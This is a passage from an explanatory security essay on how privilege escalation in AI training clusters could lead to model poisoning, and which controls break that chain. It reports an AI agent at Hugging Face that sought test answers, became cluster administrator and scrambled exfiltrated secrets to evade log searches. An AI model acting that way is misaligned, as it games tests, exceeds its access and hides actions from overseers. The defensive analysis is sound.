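In July 2024 Wiz described a similar result at SAP AI Core, a service where customers train and run models. SAP rejected privileged pods and sent each pod's traffic through a proxy that restricted where it could connect. But the restriction exempted traffic from the proxy's own user ID, and customers could run their programs under the same ID. Wiz's researchers did so and reached the internal network without needing a privileged pod. There they found an old installation service that required no login and had administrator rights over the cluster. Those rights exposed other customers' cloud credentials and private model files. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them.

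A flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift AI, fixed in 2025, needed even fewer steps. The software gave every logged-in user a role that could create jobs in any namespace. A data scientist with an ordinary notebook account could start a job in a privileged namespace under a powerful service account, and from there become administrator of the whole cluster. The flaw, CVE-2025-10725, scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Kubernetes enforced the role binding as written. Operators can search for the same mistake by listing the permissions of the built-in groups for logged-in and anonymous users. In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) applied this kind of search to more than 65,000 clusters.

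An attacker can also escalate privileges without compromising a node. 0xn3va's *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* describes a flaw in a hosted AI agent platform that let users overwrite the record of who owned an agent. By combining this with other flaws, an attacker could transfer their own agent to a victim's account and use whatever services the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Slack. LangChain, which runs the platform, fixed this within hours of the report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. A reachability calculation that covered only Kubernetes would miss this path, so the list of permissions has to include the application's own records.

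### From escalation to poisoning

Outsiders who want to poison a model have to submit more documents than the attack needs, because the filters remove some of them. Attackers with write access to the finished training set can bypass the filters, and can also change the labels on existing examples or delete documents that contradict the ones they added.

Other stores give him quicker results:

| Store | What an attacker can change | When it takes effect | What could reveal it |
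|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Documents and labels | At the next training run | Comparison with hashes kept elsewhere |
| Model store | Weights, settings and code beside them | When a server next loads the model | A signature checked before loading |
| Image registry | The software that trains or serves the model | When a pod next starts from the image | Pods that name the image by its hash |

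The accounting company's hash check on model files won't detect tampering if the hash is in the same store as the model, because an attacker with write access can replace both. Image names have a similar weakness. A pod's description often refers to an image by a label such as "latest", which anyone who controls the registry can attach to a different image. If the description gives the image's hash instead, the node will reject a substitute.

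Changes to a container image can be harder to notice than changes to the data, because a modified training program can alter examples as it reads them and leave the stored data unchanged. Replacing passwords and rebuilding nodes also doesn't repair a model trained while the attacker had access. The company needs to know when the attacker gained write access and treat everything that came out of those stores afterwards as suspect.

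An agent with write access hasn't necessarily used it. At Hugging Face, the agent held a token that could change source code, and noze reports that it opened a pull request, a proposal to change code, to test the build system. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or build changes. Since a pull request normally needs a commit on some branch, this finding presumably concerns the code that Hugging Face uses. Its published images and packages also matched their expected hashes, which is good evidence that they weren't altered, as long as the agent couldn't change the list of expected hashes.

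Dubach sensibly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone could have had write access even if no unauthorised package was found, and that data could have been taken even if the logs show no signs of bulk copying. Most of the findings also come from Hugging Face, the victim, though it published enough detail for others to check parts of them.

The agent's aim, rather than the barriers, explains the lack of tampering. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's writers, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for answers to a test, and changing a public model wouldn't have helped it find them. An intruder with the same permissions and a different aim could have tried to alter the code that processes everyone's datasets. Wiz showed that it could overwrite images, but not that anybody had done so to harm users. No poisoned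 model is known to have reached users in any of these cases, so the path from escalation to poisoning rests on demonstrated access plus an inference about what an attacker could do next. That inference is small, because the last step requires only writing to a store.

### Which controls break the chain

The most effective change in the accounting company's calculation was to give the data-processing pod no token. The Hugging Face attack also supports limiting a worker's credentials, because the worker's environment held a fixed database password that worked without any escalation. A worker that parses strangers' files should hold only the credentials its current job needs.

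Buildkite's *Job acquisition tokens for ephemeral agents* describes a way to do this for software builds. A controller keeps the powerful credential and gives each worker a token that is limited to one named job and expires after fifteen minutes by default. If the controller can't issue the token, the job waits instead of receiving the powerful credential. The controller is still a valuable target, so it shouldn't run on a node that also runs strangers' files.

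Short token lifetimes alone limit an attacker less than they seem to. The agent at Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about five a minute, so a fifteen-minute token would have covered roughly 80 of them. It needed one second to become administrator of two clusters. An attacker who still controls the node can also request a new token when the old one expires. Expiry mostly helps by making copied tokens useless after the company has removed the attacker. The narrow scope of Buildkite's tokens therefore probably protects more than their fifteen-minute limit.

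Buildkite's *Give agents only the access they need* introduced tokens that can run tests but not read secrets, or that work only in one queue, so that a company can separate release signing from routine work. These limits only help if an administrator sets them, because new tokens have full permissions by default, and busy administrators often leave defaults alone.

For AI agents that help operate a cluster, DevToCash's *Kubernetes RBAC for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a dedicated service account with read-only access to one namespace, no access to secrets, and no permission to run commands inside pods. It's an unsigned blog post, but its reasoning is sound. Model instructions and approval steps are part of the application, and if one of them fails, the credential's permissions limit the damage the agent can do.

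Putting untrusted data in a separate cluster and cloud account removes the need for many rules. If the accounting company did this, an attacker with root on a data-processing node could no longer get the deployment program's token from it, because that program would run in another cluster. Hugging Face also had several clusters, but one shared credential connected them. To keep the separation, neither side should hold a credential that the other accepts for administration. The trusted side can fetch cleaned data from the untrusted side, so the data-processing pod never needs permission to write to the main training set. Poisoned text can still reach the trusted side in that data, as it could before.

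Admission rules check a pod's settings after RBAC has allowed the request and before the cluster accepts the pod. A rule against privileged pods and mounted disks would have blocked the method the agent used to become root at Hugging Face, and would also stop the accounting company's attacker at the third pass. The usual weakness is that operators exempt the namespaces of storage and GPU drivers, so an identity that can create pods everywhere can avoid the rules by creating one there. Cluster administrators can also delete the rules. The company should therefore combine the rules with roles that limit where each identity may create pods, and allow very few identities into the exempt namespaces.

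Signing keys belong outside the cluster because a stolen key is worse than a stolen token. A token represents one identity for a limited time, but whoever has the key can issue tokens for any identity the key covers, with any expiry date the system accepts. A separate signing service can keep the key in hardware and return only signatures. An attacker with the right credential can still get things signed, much as the altered SolarWinds software got a valid signature, but the service can log each request and the company can stop him by revoking the credential. If he has copied the key, the company must replace it and reject every token signed with the old one.

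Revocation also depends on knowing what the attacker took, which logs may not show clearly. The agent at Hugging Face compressed and scrambled what it sent out, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Investigators recovered the rest after they worked out the scrambling key. It is safer for the accounting company to use the reachability calculation, and it should replace every credential that an attacker in the data-processing pod could have obtained, including those that don't appear in its logs.
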